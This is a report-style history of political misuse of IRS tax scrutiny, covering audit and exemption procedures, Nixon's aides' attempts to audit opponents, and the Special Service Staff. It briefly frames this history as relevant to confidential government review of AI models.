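# Political Use of Confidential Tax Scrutiny, from Nixon's Enemies List to the 2013 IRS Exemption Controversy, and Its Lessons for Reviewing AI Developers

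## How tax scrutiny works and when it becomes political

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is the U.S. federal tax agency. It can demand records from people and organizations, question them to check what they report, and bill them for more tax. It also decides which organizations qualify for exemption from income tax. The agency does this work in confidence, and its officials have wide freedom to choose whom they examine.

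Politicians have tried to exploit that freedom. In the early 1970s, President Richard Nixon's White House gave the IRS lists of opponents to audit. In 2013, an inspector general reported that IRS staff had singled out applicants for tax exemption by names such as "Tea Party," a conservative movement. Readers need to know how ordinary tax scrutiny works to judge such episodes. That knowledge also helps with newer kinds of confidential government review, such as the examination of AI models before release.

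### Who runs the agency

The IRS is part of the Treasury Department. The president nominates its commissioner, the Senate confirms the nominee, and the commissioner reports to the Treasury secretary, a member of the president's cabinet. Career civil servants handle individual cases. Brookings' *Nonpartisanship*, part of a project that tracks the IRS, credits the agency's heavy reliance on career staff with long protecting it from political interference.

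The office of IRS commissioner was vacant in 2026. Federal law generally limits acting service to 210 days, as Bloomberg Government's *Treasury's Bessent Drops Acting IRS Chief Title, Keeps Tasks* (2026) explained, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had reached that limit as acting commissioner. On March 13 the IRS (2026) announced that he would still perform the commissioner's duties, while a chief executive, Frank Bisignano, ran daily operations and reported to him. The post was still vacant in October, according to Can We Still Govern?'s *Things Really Are Getting Worse at IRS*, after seven commissioners had come and gone in 2025. During those months, there was no Senate-confirmed commissioner between the president's cabinet and the people who select audits.

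### How an audit starts and ends

An audit, or examination, is a check of a taxpayer's books and records against the tax return. The law firm of Sam Brotman puts the audit rate at about 0.4 percent for individual returns overall and 8.5 percent for those that report more than $10 million in income.

According to the IRS, the initial selection of returns for audit is often done by computer, using a statistical formula that compares each return with the norm for similar returns. The agency builds those norms by auditing a random sample. An audit of one taxpayer can also lead to an audit of a business partner or investor. The IRS also gets leads from whistleblowers and other outsiders.

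The IRS notifies the taxpayer of an audit by mail. An examiner then works by letter or in person and asks for specific documents. The audit usually covers returns from the past three years and seldom goes back more than six. If the records support the return, nothing changes. Otherwise, the examiner proposes changes, which the taxpayer can accept or dispute. A taxpayer who disputes them can ask to meet with a manager, try mediation, go to an independent appeals office inside the IRS, or petition the US Tax Court. These remedies concern the tax bill and offer little to a taxpayer who objects to being selected for an audit.

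A separate unit examines organizations that already have tax-exempt status. *IRS Examination Selection* (2015), a study by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), counted 1.6 million exempt organizations and 8,084 completed examinations in fiscal year 2014. That year the IRS examined 0.66 percent of charities and 0.71 percent of social welfare groups. Anyone may send the unit a complaint. Complaints about political activity go to a committee of managers. According to GAO, the IRS has picked the committee's members at random for two-year terms since July 2015. The IRS can revoke an organization's exemption if its violations are serious enough.

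### How an organization becomes tax-exempt

Two sections of the tax code matter most for political groups. Section 501(c)(3) covers charities, and section 501(c)(4) covers social welfare groups, which exist to promote the common good of a community. The two types of group face different rules on political campaign intervention, which means participating in a campaign for or against a candidate. The comparison below is based on one by the IRS's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA, 2013), and adds a notice requirement that Congress enacted at the end of 2015.

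| | Charity, 501(c)(3) | Social welfare group, 501(c)(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Donors can deduct their gifts | Yes | No |
| Campaign intervention | None | Some, if it is not the primary activity |
| Lobbying on legislation | Limited | Unlimited, if it serves the group's purpose |
| Must apply to the IRS | Yes, apart from churches and very small groups | No, but must notify the IRS |

At the time of TIGTA's review, applications for tax-exempt status went to the Determinations Unit in Cincinnati, Ohio. Of the applications the unit closed in fiscal year 2012, it approved 70 percent on a first reading, with few or no further questions. The rest waited five months on average for a specialist, who wrote to the applicant for more information and made a decision. Specialists could ask a technical office in Washington for help. Social welfare groups can declare themselves exempt without applying, but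 many apply anyway because, as GAO points out, recognition by the IRS reassures potential donors.

The limit on campaigning by social welfare groups is vague. Congress wrote that they must operate "exclusively" for social welfare, but the IRS reads this as "primarily." Campaigning does not count as social welfare, so a group may campaign as long as something else is its main activity. The law sets no exact percentage. Bond Case Briefs' *EO Training Materials Suggest 51 Percent Threshold for Social Welfare Activity* (2014) summarized notes for IRS instructors that gave 51 percent as the general understanding of "primary." Bolder Advocacy's *Election Year Activities for 501c4 Social Welfare Organizations* (2018) was more cautious, advising groups to keep political spending under 30 to 40 percent of the total and noting that the IRS may also consider volunteers' work. Congress's spending bill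 for 2016 barred the IRS from using any money that year to write a clearer rule, according to Alliance for Justice's *Primer on Social Welfare Organizations* (2018).

### Secrecy, discretion and what scrutiny costs

The law requires taxpayers to give the IRS the details of their finances, and in return section 6103 of the tax code makes those details confidential. The IRS also keeps its formula for scoring returns secret, because people who knew it could write their returns to beat it.

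IRS employees have discretion over which returns to examine because the agency has far more returns than examiners. IRS guidance on choosing returns refers to the efficient use of limited staff and leaves the choice to employees' professional judgment. Staff make thousands of such choices for exempt organizations alone, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Watchdogs say more oversight of IRS needed as it investigates nonprofits* (2015). GAO looked at cases in which staff had chosen an organization for examination and then dropped it, and estimated that 12 to 34 percent of the files lacked the required manager's sign-off. PBS reported that GAO found a risk of improper audits but no evidence of any.

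Secrecy and discretion are each defensible, but together they prevent the target of an audit from comparing its treatment with anyone else's, because it sees only its own file. Reporters and rivals see no files, and IRS officials generally cannot disclose other taxpayers' files to answer accusations of bias.

A tax examination burdens even a taxpayer who has done nothing wrong, who has to find documents, answer letters and often pay a lawyer or accountant. In Mondaq's *Knock-Knock*, a former IRS fraud counsel advises exempt organizations to keep a master log of board minutes, grant agreements, bank statements and employee files in case investigators call, and warns of damage to their reputations. For an applicant, the main harm may be delay, since a group formed to speak in an election gets little from an approval that arrives after the vote. TIGTA reviewed 296 applications that the IRS had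 set aside as possibly political. By December 17, 2012, the agency had denied none of them, but 160 were still open after 206 to 1,138 days, some of them through two election cycles.

Tax scrutiny can also discourage donors. The IRS asked some of those applicants to list past and future contributors, which TIGTA judged unnecessary. Social welfare groups do not have to publish their donors' names, so supporters who gave on that understanding have reason to hesitate once the government asks for those names. Even if the IRS later approves the application, the group does not recover the gifts it lost while waiting.

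### What counts as politicized scrutiny

Defining political tax scrutiny requires a baseline of normal practice. The Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations, which investigated abuses by intelligence agencies, described one in *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976). It wrote that the IRS normally directs its investigators at taxpayers in proportion to the compliance problems they present, an approach called "balanced tax enforcement." The IRS's *Policy Statement 1-236* (2016), which was still in the agency's manual in June 2026, tells employees to use professional judgment rather than personal opinions and says that no one person can control selection. However, the Washington Examiner's *Watchdog* reported that GAO found one large IRS division had never defined "fairness and integrity" for its audit selection.

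In this report, tax scrutiny is politicized when a taxpayer's political identity or usefulness affects whether, how or for how long officials examine that taxpayer, and tax law gives no reason for the difference.

Whether an audit is political depends on why officials opened it, not on whether the taxpayer is guilty. An audit of a tax cheat is political if officials looked only because of the cheat's party, and an audit of an innocent taxpayer is not political merely because it wasted time. Two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Raphael Warnock, took much the same view in a September 2026 letter about reported plans to strip left-leaning nonprofits of their tax exemptions. Common Dreams' *'Tomorrow, It Could Be Any of Us'* quotes them as saying that groups that break the rules should face enforcement whatever their politics, and that no group should face scrutiny because officials dislike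 its views.

The abuse takes four forms. The crudest is to order an audit of a named person. Steuerle recounts in *How Norms and Laws Might Further Limit Executive Branch Influence Over Investigations* that Nixon's aides tried this with a list of about 200 Democrats, which the commissioner and the Treasury secretary locked in a safe. Such an order needs a willing official to carry it out, and whoever receives it becomes a witness.

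Officials can also select a whole group by belief, using a rule that names no one until a clerk applies it. Outsiders find this hard to detect. *IRS investigations raise new concerns about policing political speech*, from the free-speech organization FIRE, describes a current example, in which IRS investigators serve on a task force under a presidential memorandum that treats "anti-capitalism" and similar views as signs of political violence. Some of their cases may well involve crimes, but outsiders cannot tell without the files whether an investigation began with someone's conduct or their opinions.

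The third form is taking information from tax files. The Senate committee found that the FBI and the CIA could get tax returns without giving a specific purpose, and that the FBI used returns to disrupt its targets' lives by causing audits. Reading someone's file for a political purpose is an examination with no reason in tax law, so the definition covers it even if no audit follows.

The last form of political abuse is sparing friends. *Things Really Are Getting Worse at IRS* reports that a Trump administration official twice asked for a review of audits of a "high profile friend of the president." Favoritism may be the hardest abuse to catch, because the person who benefits has no reason to report it and nobody else can find out about it.

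### Three invented cases

The IRS takes true information from people with all sorts of grudges. Suppose an aide to a Senate candidate, hoping to win the election, mails the IRS copies of a second set of books that the rival candidate really does keep. The resulting audit is not politicized if the agency would act on the same evidence from a bookkeeper with no interest in politics.

The verdict on this story would change in two cases. If officials pursue tips from one party's aides and shelve equally good tips from the other's, they need a reason for the difference in treatment, and tax law doesn't provide one even though it supports each audit. And if the aide works in the White House, asking for the audit is a crime under section 7217 of the tax code, however good the evidence.

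Suppose the IRS draws returns at random for its research sample, and one belongs to a well-known critic of the president. The selection is not political, but it will look suspicious, and such coincidences are common. If critics resemble other filers, an overall audit rate of 0.4 percent gives about a one-in-three chance that at least one of 100 critics will be audited over a given year's returns. Among 100 critics who each report more than $10 million, the expected number of audits is eight or nine. Politics could still enter after a random selection if the examiner recognizes the name and asks for more documents or keeps the case open longer, which is why the definition covers how and for how long a person is examined, as well as whether they are examined at all.

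The last case is an applicant, an imaginary group called Better Roads Now that seeks recognition under section 501(c)(4). It plans town meetings on highway spending, a guide to legislators' votes, and October advertisements criticizing a governor running for reelection. The law requires IRS officials to assess the group's politics. They must decide which of these activities amount to campaign intervention and then whether those activities together outweigh everything else the group does.

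Even distinguishing campaigning from issue advocacy is difficult. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2024), a guide for members of Congress, lists the factors the IRS weighs when a charity speaks on a public issue. They include whether the message identifies a candidate, whether it approves or disapproves of the candidate's positions, how close to the election it runs, and whether the issue divides the candidates. There is no formula for combining these factors. By these measures the October advertisements look like campaigning, but less so if a highway bill reaches the governor's desk that same week.

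This case is the hardest of the three because the usual test doesn't work. With the tip and the random draw, an investigator can ask whether the IRS would have done the same thing if the taxpayer's politics were absent. With Better Roads Now, removing the politics would remove the facts officials must judge. The investigator can only reverse the politics and ask whether officials would have asked the same questions, and taken as long, if the advertisements had attacked the governor's opponent. The law lets officials consider how much a group campaigns, but never which side it favors. However, there is seldom a real group that differs only in the side it supports, and the "primary activity" rule is vague enough that two honest officials could disagree, or a biased one could conceal the bias.

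Outside pressure makes matters worse. TIGTA noted that during the 2012 election cycle, some members of Congress complained to the IRS of selective enforcement, while several asked it to investigate social welfare groups that campaigned too much. Staff with many applications to review will also look for shortcuts, and a group's name or slogan is far quicker to check than its activities. TIGTA held that cases should be chosen only on the basis of activities. Employees in Cincinnati told the inspectors that they had used "Tea Party" as shorthand for all potentially political applications. Even if that was sincere, the term referred to one side of politics, while the legal test concerned only how much political activity a group engaged in.

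## The Nixon White House and audits of named opponents

From 1970 to 1972, President Nixon's aides repeatedly tried to have the IRS audit people they considered enemies, and to find out what was in their tax files. These efforts were separate from the Special Service Staff, a secret IRS unit that chose targets based on their beliefs. The fullest collection of evidence is the House Judiciary Committee's *Statement of Information* (1974). Staff lawyers assembled it but left all conclusions to the committee's members, who later approved an article of impeachment that included misuse of the IRS. Book VIII, on the IRS, has 28 numbered statements of fact, each followed by supporting memos, testimony and affidavits.

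The evidence is uneven. Aides' memos show what they wanted at the time but seldom what happened next, so a memo requesting an audit doesn't prove that anyone opened one. Two former IRS commissioners swore affidavits from memory, without their old files, and one of them dated a telephone call to the summer of 1970, though it must have come before a memo written that March. The chief witness, White House counsel John Dean, had taken part in much of what he described, and former colleagues contradicted him. For each attempt, readers need to know what the aides asked for, which official they asked, and what the IRS did.

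### The Wallace leak and Thrower's resignation

In early 1970 the IRS was investigating whether money from George Wallace's 1968 presidential campaign had ended up in private hands, and whether his brother Gerald had hidden income. H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff, told a White House lawyer, Clark Mollenhoff, to get a report on the case. Mollenhoff questioned the instruction until Haldeman assured him that the president wanted the report. IRS Commissioner Randolph Thrower supplied a summary. He and Mollenhoff had agreed earlier that the law allowed disclosure when a request was made for the president in connection with his official duties.

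Mollenhoff gave the report to Haldeman on March 21. On April 13 the columnist Jack Anderson described the investigation in the Washington Post. Thrower asked Vernon Acree, the assistant commissioner who ran the IRS's internal inspection branch, to trace the leak. Acree reported that the column had clearly come from Thrower's own memo, and that he had found no sign of a leak at the IRS or the Treasury.

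Mollenhoff told Thrower that the leak had come from the highest level of the White House. Thrower and the IRS's chief counsel then went to see Haldeman and John Ehrlichman, another senior aide, and reminded them that unauthorized disclosure was a crime. The two men promised to help prevent another leak but did not say who was responsible. Mollenhoff later swore that he had given the report only to Haldeman. His account supports Acree's, so the evidence does not depend only on Acree, who later passed tax information to the White House himself.

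Thrower's longer quarrel with the White House was over jobs. Tax Notes' *Nixon Aide Tried to Weaponize the IRS by Pressuring the Commissioner* (2023) quotes an April 1970 memo in which the Nixon adviser Pat Buchanan complained to Haldeman that the IRS had 175 senior posts and the administration had filled none. Buchanan thought that about ten loyal and competent men could take control of the agency. But a 1952 reorganization had left the commissioner as its only presidential appointee, so loyalists would have to enter through career posts, where the commissioner could block them.

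That summer the White House proposed John Caulfield, the head of security for the president's office, to direct the IRS division that enforced the laws on alcohol, tobacco and firearms. The director supervised more than 1,000 employees and the collection of about $7 billion a year in taxes. Thrower judged Caulfield unqualified, and the White House backed down. Gordon Liddy, a Treasury official who later went to prison over the Watergate burglary, was interested in the same job, and Thrower discouraged him too.

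In November the White House proposed instead that Caulfield run the division's enforcement branch, which would become separate and report directly to the commissioner. Thrower could find no reasonable justification for the change and feared that the branch could become "a personal police force" without the protection of career staff. When the Treasury's under secretary relayed an order to go ahead, Thrower answered that if the White House insisted, he would consider his usefulness as commissioner at an end. A day or two later the White House dropped the plan.

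By January 1971 Thrower had decided to resign, but first he wanted to warn Nixon in person that any suggestion of political influence on the IRS would damage the administration and the tax system. Treasury Secretary David Kennedy tried to arrange a meeting, but Haldeman told him that the president did not like such conferences. Thrower took his concerns to Attorney General John Mitchell, who agreed to pass them on. Nixon's appointments secretary eventually told Thrower that the president had received his views and saw no need to meet. Thrower then submitted his resignation. He would probably have lost the job anyway, since Nixon wrote that same month, according to Tax Notes, that he wanted the commissioner removed "at the earliest feasible opportunity."

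### Finding a commissioner who would cooperate

Nixon's taping system recorded him describing the new IRS commissioner he wanted. "I want to be sure he is a ruthless son of a bitch," he said. The commissioner was to do as he was told, show Nixon any tax return he asked for, and pursue the administration's enemies but not its friends.

Mitchell recommended Johnnie Walters, who ran the Justice Department's tax division, as someone who would cooperate. According to Tax Notes, Haldeman said on another tape that Walters got the nomination because of this assurance. Walters took office on August 6, 1971.

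Within three months, White House aides were complaining about Walters as well. Dean and Caulfield, who by then worked for Dean, prepared papers for Haldeman to use in a meeting with the Treasury secretary or Walters. The first line stated the aim, which was to "make IRS politically responsive." Dean wrote that the administration had failed to get information about its enemies from the IRS, to prompt audits of people who deserved them, and to place Nixon's supporters in the agency. He wanted Haldeman to insist that "discreet political action and investigations" were part of the commissioner's job, and he wanted direct access to Walters without going through the Treasury.

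Dean testified that he delivered the papers. Haldeman could not remember seeing them or having any such conversation with the Treasury secretary. He did recall a feeling in the White House that IRS employees, many of them hired under Democratic presidents, looked harder at Nixon's supporters than at his opponents. He said he had never investigated whether this was true. Aides who believed it could regard their own demands as correcting a bias. Dean wrote that Democratic administrations had used the IRS "most effectively."

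### The opponents lists of 1971

The White House also kept lists of its opponents. In June 1971 George Bell, an aide to Nixon's political adviser Charles Colson, circulated one to several colleagues. Colson's staff sent out additions and deletions for a year, until Dean's file was several inches thick.

The lists came with ideas for acting against the people on them. In July, Dean sent a colleague tax papers on the Brookings Institution, a research organization planning a study of the Vietnam War, and noted that it held large government contracts. Haldeman wrote on a copy that the contracts should be turned off. Caulfield later testified that he believed the tax papers were public.

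On August 16, Dean turned this approach into a general plan. He wrote that the question was how to "use the available federal machinery to screw our political enemies." Senior staff would name people they thought deserved a hard time. A coordinator would find out what dealings each of them had with the federal government and act on the findings with the support of agency heads. Dean listed grants, contracts, lawsuits and prosecutions, ending with "etc.," but did not mention audits. He recommended starting with no more than ten targets, since a small project would be less visible and more likely to achieve something. To the best of Dean's recollection, the memo went to Haldeman and Ehrlichman. Ehrlichman testified that he could not recall receiving anything of the kind.

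On September 9, Colson wrote to Dean that he had checked his top priorities in blue. According to Dean, Colson attached a list of 20 people headed "Opponent Priority Activity," with check marks beside 11 names. The list included Democratic fundraisers, union leaders, the congressmen John Conyers and Ronald Dellums, the CBS reporter Daniel Schorr and the actor Paul Newman. Each name had a short comment on why the person mattered. According to these comments, success against Arnold Picker, who was raising money for Senator Edmund Muskie's presidential campaign, would be "debilitating" to the campaign, and a scandal involving Morton Halperin of the advocacy group Common Cause would be "most helpful."

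Five days later Dean sent Haldeman's assistant a list of 16 names, most of them from Colson's selection. He asked his colleagues to keep the total to 20 or fewer and said he would await their review before acting. Dean testified that the list came back and he put it in his file. When a senator asked what had happened to the people on it, Dean said he could not answer and that, as far as he was concerned, it had been an exercise he never intended to carry out.

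Haldeman and Colson gave innocent explanations for the lists. Haldeman told the Senate committee investigating Watergate that Nixon's supporters had complained that vocal critics, especially of his Vietnam policy, were being invited to White House events and appointed to honorary boards. He said the lists allowed staff to withhold those courtesies. Colson wrote that Bell's list was mainly for the White House social and personnel offices. He denied that he or his staff had prepared the separate list of 20.

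Managing invitations is a believable purpose for Bell's general list, and the social secretary, Lucy Winchester, was among those who received updates. But that purpose would not need help from agency heads or comments on how useful a scandal would be. In his letter, Colson himself distinguished Bell's record keeping from what he called Dean's project to "screw political enemies."

Colson had also asked for action on at least one opponent's taxes. In June 1972 he told Dean that he had a tip about errors in the returns of Harold Gibbons, a Teamsters vice president whom he called "an all out enemy." He wanted the case started at once and asked whether the tip would earn an informer's fee. Dean testified that he put the memo in his file, where it stayed.

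### The side channel through Vernon Acree

Much of this paperwork never reached the IRS. But Caulfield had a friend there, Acree, who could get things done without the commissioner. Acree was the official Thrower had asked to trace the Wallace leak.

The White House had an official way to get some tax information. The IRS recorded 477 White House requests for tax checks in the first half of 1972 and 438 in the second. Ehrlichman described such checks as routine screening of people the president might appoint. But Caulfield's requests to Acree went outside that system. The House Judiciary Committee published his memos and testimony about a group of cases from the autumn of 1971.

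| Person | What White House aides sought | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Billy Graham, evangelist and friend of Nixon | News of an audit already under way | Acree passed on details from a confidential IRS report |
| John Wayne, actor and Nixon supporter | Signs that the IRS was harassing him | Acree supplied audit histories for Wayne and eight other entertainers |
| Lawrence Goldberg, recruit to Nixon's campaign | A check on his finances | Acree supplied records of his charitable gifts, including a copied page from a tax return |
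| Emile de Antonio, maker of a film mocking Nixon, and his distributor | Audits, at Caulfield's suggestion | Dean did not agree, according to Caulfield |
| Robert Greene, newspaper reporter | An audit | Acree told Caulfield that an anonymous letter was the way to start one, and later that someone had followed this procedure |
| Three or four people whose names Caulfield could not recall | Full audits | Acree told Dean he would give it his attention, then agreed with Caulfield to do nothing |

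Caulfield's memo on Graham listed four tax years under audit and the gifts that interested the auditors, such as free construction work and clothing. Caulfield also warned that the inquiry might reach the press because investigators were contacting Graham's donors. Haldeman's assistant forwarded the memo with a note asking whether they could do anything to help. Haldeman wrote "No, it's already covered" underneath.

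The note could mean that someone had intervened, or only that someone was monitoring the matter. Dean testified that Nixon had asked for the IRS to be "turned off" his friends. The staff of the congressional tax committee, then called the Joint Committee on Internal Revenue Taxation, later examined the cases of seven people whom the press or witnesses had named as favored friends of the White House. The IRS had audited all seven, so they were not completely immune, but the audits could still have been lenient.

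To find out whether the IRS had singled out Wayne, Acree compared Wayne's audit history with those of other politically active entertainers in a similar financial position, including Jerry Lewis, Lucille Ball and Ronald Reagan, then governor of California. Caulfield concluded that Wayne's complaint was too weak to pursue. The method was sound, and an inspector investigating bias might use it, but here a White House aide received the confidential records of eight other people as a favor to Wayne.

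Caulfield testified that he wanted to know whether Goldberg was solvent enough to take a campaign job, but his memos suggest he was interested in Goldberg's Jewish ties. Goldberg was to work on Jewish outreach, and Caulfield raised "a potential question of loyalty." After seeing the tax records, he told Dean that they showed "extremely heavy" involvement in Jewish organizations and that Mitchell, who was about to run the campaign, should be discreetly told.

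Greene's case came closest to a successful secret audit of an opponent. He led a team at the Long Island newspaper Newsday that spent six months investigating the business dealings of Charles "Bebe" Rebozo, a close friend of Nixon. After the series appeared in October 1971, Haldeman told Dean that one of the writers should have some problems. Dean testified that he did not have the nerve to call Walters, so he spoke to Caulfield. Caulfield went to Acree, who said an anonymous letter to the IRS could sometimes trigger an audit. Dean told Caulfield to go ahead.

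Caulfield never claimed to have seen a letter and did not know whether an audit had followed, but Dean came away believing that one had. Greene told the Joint Committee's staff that New York State, not the IRS, had audited him. The state had acted under a program for exchanging tax information with the federal government. After speaking to the state's auditor, other officials in the state tax department, and Greene himself, the staff concluded that the audit was unrelated to his status as a White House enemy. The evidence therefore points to an attempt to have Greene audited, and probably a letter, but not to a federal audit.

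### An early interview for Lawrence O'Brien

The following summer, Ehrlichman got further with Lawrence O'Brien, the chairman of the Democratic National Committee, by going through the Treasury secretary. The IRS was investigating billionaire Howard Hughes's businesses and had learned that they had paid O'Brien and his associates substantial sums. It included the payments in one of the monthly "sensitive case reports" it prepared to inform the commissioner and the Treasury secretary of inquiries into prominent people. Ehrlichman also saw the report, with a note from Roger Barth, Walters's special assistant.

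Ehrlichman took the matter to George Shultz, who had become Treasury secretary that year, and Shultz asked Walters to look into it. Walters found that O'Brien had reported large amounts of income. The IRS had already examined his returns for 1970 and 1971, collected a small additional payment for one of those years, and closed both examinations. Shultz reported this to Ehrlichman, who was not satisfied.

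The IRS still needed to interview O'Brien about Hughes. Its policy in 1972 was to postpone sensitive cases until after the November election if it could do so without losing revenue or weakening its position. Walters swore that the agency would probably have waited in this case but held the interview in August because of the inquiries from higher officials. At one point local agents had arranged to see O'Brien's son instead. Shultz told Walters that Ehrlichman wanted them to question the father, and Walters agreed. Walters did not know how Ehrlichman had learned such details.

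O'Brien cooperated, though he gave the agents limited time and suggested leaving any further interview until after the election. On about August 29, Shultz, Walters and Barth telephoned Ehrlichman together and told him that the IRS had nothing more to do. Ehrlichman told Walters that he was "goddamn tired" of his foot-dragging. After the call, Walters told Shultz that he would give up his job any time Shultz wanted it.

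Ehrlichman testified in 1974 that he had wanted the IRS to find something on O'Brien and "send him to jail before the election." He also argued that the IRS was treating the parties unequally, because the newspapers were full of audits of Republicans while O'Brien's was on hold. His complaint would have been fair if the agency had applied its election-year policy to only one party, but the only evidence he mentioned was what he had read in the papers.

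The IRS had a good tax reason to interview O'Brien and would have done so eventually. Ehrlichman sped up the interview for political reasons, but he could not change the result. The same investigation also touched the president's friend Rebozo and his brother Donald. Ehrlichman testified that Barth, an IRS official, asked him for a "green light" before the IRS interviewed them. Although Ehrlichman gave it, Barth had sought White House permission to question people close to the president while the White House was pushing the IRS to question his opponent sooner.

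### The list of McGovern's staff and donors

On September 11, 1972, two weeks after Ehrlichman's telephone call, Dean summoned Walters to his office and handed him a list of people who worked for or had given money to Senator George McGovern, Nixon's Democratic opponent. Dean wanted the IRS to examine or investigate them.

Popular accounts often call the McGovern list the "enemies list," as does Tax Notes, but it was different from the lists of 1971. Those circulated within the White House, and the priority lists held 20 names or fewer. Dean gave the McGovern list directly to the head of the IRS. It contained several hundred names, well above the 200 or so in Steuerle's account. The campaign staff and advisers on it included O'Brien, whose case the IRS had just closed. The donors included the economist John Kenneth Galbraith and the actors Gene Hackman and Burt Lancaster.

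The two efforts overlapped. Paul Newman and the philanthropist Stewart Mott were on the list of 20 and also among McGovern's donors. Dean also testified that he had put a list of McGovern's campaign staff, drawn up at Ehrlichman's direction, into his general enemies file.

According to Walters's notes of the meeting, Ehrlichman had asked for the list to see what information the IRS could develop. Dean said the president had not asked him to do this, and he did not know whether Nixon had asked anyone else. He hoped the IRS could act without causing "ripples." Walters replied that compliance would be disastrous for the IRS and the administration, and would make Watergate, the break-in at Democratic headquarters that June, look like a "Sunday school picnic." He asked whether Dean had spoken to Shultz. Dean had not, so Walters said he would speak to Shultz himself and recommend that they do nothing.

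On September 13, Walters showed Shultz the list. Shultz looked at it briefly and told him to do nothing. Walters sealed it in an envelope and put it in his office safe.

Nixon heard about the resistance on September 15. Tax Notes describes the tape of his meeting that day with Haldeman and Dean, who complained that there was "not a dime's worth of difference" between Thrower and Walters. Nixon said Walters would be out after the election. He wanted future orders to go directly to the commissioner and added, "I don't want George Shultz ever raising a question."

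The three men also discussed how to disguise a search through Democrats' tax files. Haldeman suggested also pulling many Republicans' files but not looking at them, and Nixon approved. An outsider who counted only the files the IRS pulled would have thought the program was even-handed.

Dean called Walters again on about September 25 to ask about progress, and Walters said there had been none. Dean then asked whether the IRS might develop information on 50, 60 or 70 of the names. Walters said that this too would be "inviting disaster" but agreed to consult Shultz again. On about September 29, the two men again decided to do nothing. When Dean first approached Walters, he had said he did not know whether the president was involved. By the time Dean made his second request, Nixon had told Dean and Haldeman that he wanted the IRS to investigate his opponents.

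Walters swore that he never gave a name from the list to anyone at the IRS. He took the sealed envelope with him when he left office in April 1973, and that July he handed it to the Joint Committee at its written request. The committee's staff found no evidence that the IRS had screened the returns of anyone on the list because of White House pressure.

### Why quiet requests got further

Some open White House requests to the IRS commissioner succeeded. Thrower supplied the report on Wallace, and Walters's staff interviewed O'Brien ahead of schedule. In both cases the IRS already had an investigation under way, so the commissioner could find a proper reason to help. But Dean offered Walters no evidence that anyone on the McGovern list had broken the tax laws, and the people on it had only their support for a candidate in common.

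The size of the request also raised the risk of exposure, because Walters would have had to involve many employees in examining hundreds of people, and any of them might have noticed the pattern and talked. Dean understood this risk. In 1971 he had urged his colleagues to keep their targets few, and after Walters refused the full McGovern list, Dean tried again with a fraction of it. The papers that he and Caulfield prepared for Haldeman include similar advice from a source inside the IRS, who warned that a formal request to audit a group would have to go through Donald Bacon, an assistant commissioner whom the White House regarded as a hostile Democrat. The source thought it safer to choose one target, preferably in the New York area, whom the IRS could audit without an obvious trail back to the White House.

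Walters was also protected by reporting to Shultz, the Treasury secretary. He could delay his reply, get a second opinion and share responsibility for the refusal. A president who wanted to punish them would have had to remove two senior officials, and either could have explained why he had left. Dean had earlier demanded access to Walters without Treasury clearance, which would have taken away that protection.

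Acree could look at a file and tell Caulfield what was in it without anyone's agreement. He was unlikely to be caught, because his own branch investigated leaks. The White House obtained tax information on at least 11 people through him in the autumn of 1971. But Acree could not carry out an audit alone. Examiners elsewhere would have had to open the case and find something to question, so he suggested an anonymous letter. When Dean asked Acree for three or four more audits, he and Caulfield quietly dropped the matter. Caulfield testified that he knew such audits would be improper.

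There may have been other, undiscovered successes. The requests to Acree are known largely because Caulfield put them in writing and investigators obtained the memos. If an anonymous letter had led to an audit, the IRS's file might have shown only an ordinary tip. On the September 15 tape, Dean told Nixon that "a man who could do it", probably Acree, had been getting him material from the IRS but had since been promoted to another job.

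The open refusals depended on who held the two offices, and Nixon intended to replace Walters and to dismiss Shultz if he objected. Walters left the following spring. In June 1973 Dean told the Senate about the plans for the IRS. When reporters asked the new commissioner, Donald Alexander, for his response, he said that if the White House had wanted someone responsive to its requirements, "they have appointed the wrong man."

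## Choosing targets by belief: the Special Service Staff

Walters could lock the McGovern list in a safe because a White House lawyer had given him several hundred names without a tax reason for examining any of them. Meanwhile, a secret unit at IRS headquarters called the Special Service Staff was reviewing the taxes of thousands of political activists, and it didn't need a list from the White House. It asked other agencies to identify extremists and put the names they supplied through a routine check. Targets did not need a commissioner's approval, and no single request looked like an order to go after an enemy.

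Congressional staff published two studies of the unit: the Senate Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights' *Political intelligence in Internal Revenue Service, Special Service Staff* (1974) and the Joint Committee on Internal Revenue Taxation's *Investigation of Special Service Staff of Internal Revenue Service* (1975). The Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations, known as the Church Committee, then interviewed employees in the district offices that had received the unit's cases. It also described a similar earlier program under a Democratic president.

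### Kennedy's remark and the audits of 1961

In November 1961, President John F. Kennedy criticized right-wing extremists in two speeches. At a news conference on November 29, a reporter asked him about the large contributions such groups were said to receive. Kennedy replied that the government could not interfere with anyone's opinions as long as the groups complied with the tax laws. He added that he was sure the tax agency looked into that.

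The next day William Loeb, the IRS's assistant commissioner for compliance, sent a press clipping of these remarks to the head of the Audit Division. Loeb wrote that the agency ought to know whether the groups were complying, and he arranged for Mitchell Rogovin, a lawyer on the commissioner's staff, to supply names for a sample check. In December Rogovin produced a list of 18 organizations, taking some from that month's issues of Time and Newsweek. He apparently had no information that any of them had broken the tax laws. This began the Ideological Organizations Audit Project.

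Kennedy had stated the law fairly and had not asked for any audits. Loeb took a passing remark as a signal to act, and Rogovin chose groups because they were in the news. Together they turned the president's irritation into a set of audits, though no one gave an improper order.

IRS officials knew the project might look politically biased. In March 1962 the audit director explained that he was writing "political action organizations" instead of "right-wing organizations" to avoid giving the impression that the agency was singling out an ideology. Rogovin supplied a list of 19 left-wing groups in April. In May the commissioner, Mortimer Caplin, told the Treasury that it would be prudent to examine some of these groups to avoid charges of favoritism. By February 1963 the IRS had audited nine right-wing organizations and four left-wing ones. It recommended revoking the exemptions of two right-wing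 organizations and making no changes for the left-wing ones. It had also looked for donors who were wrongly deducting gifts to non-exempt groups, and had found none.

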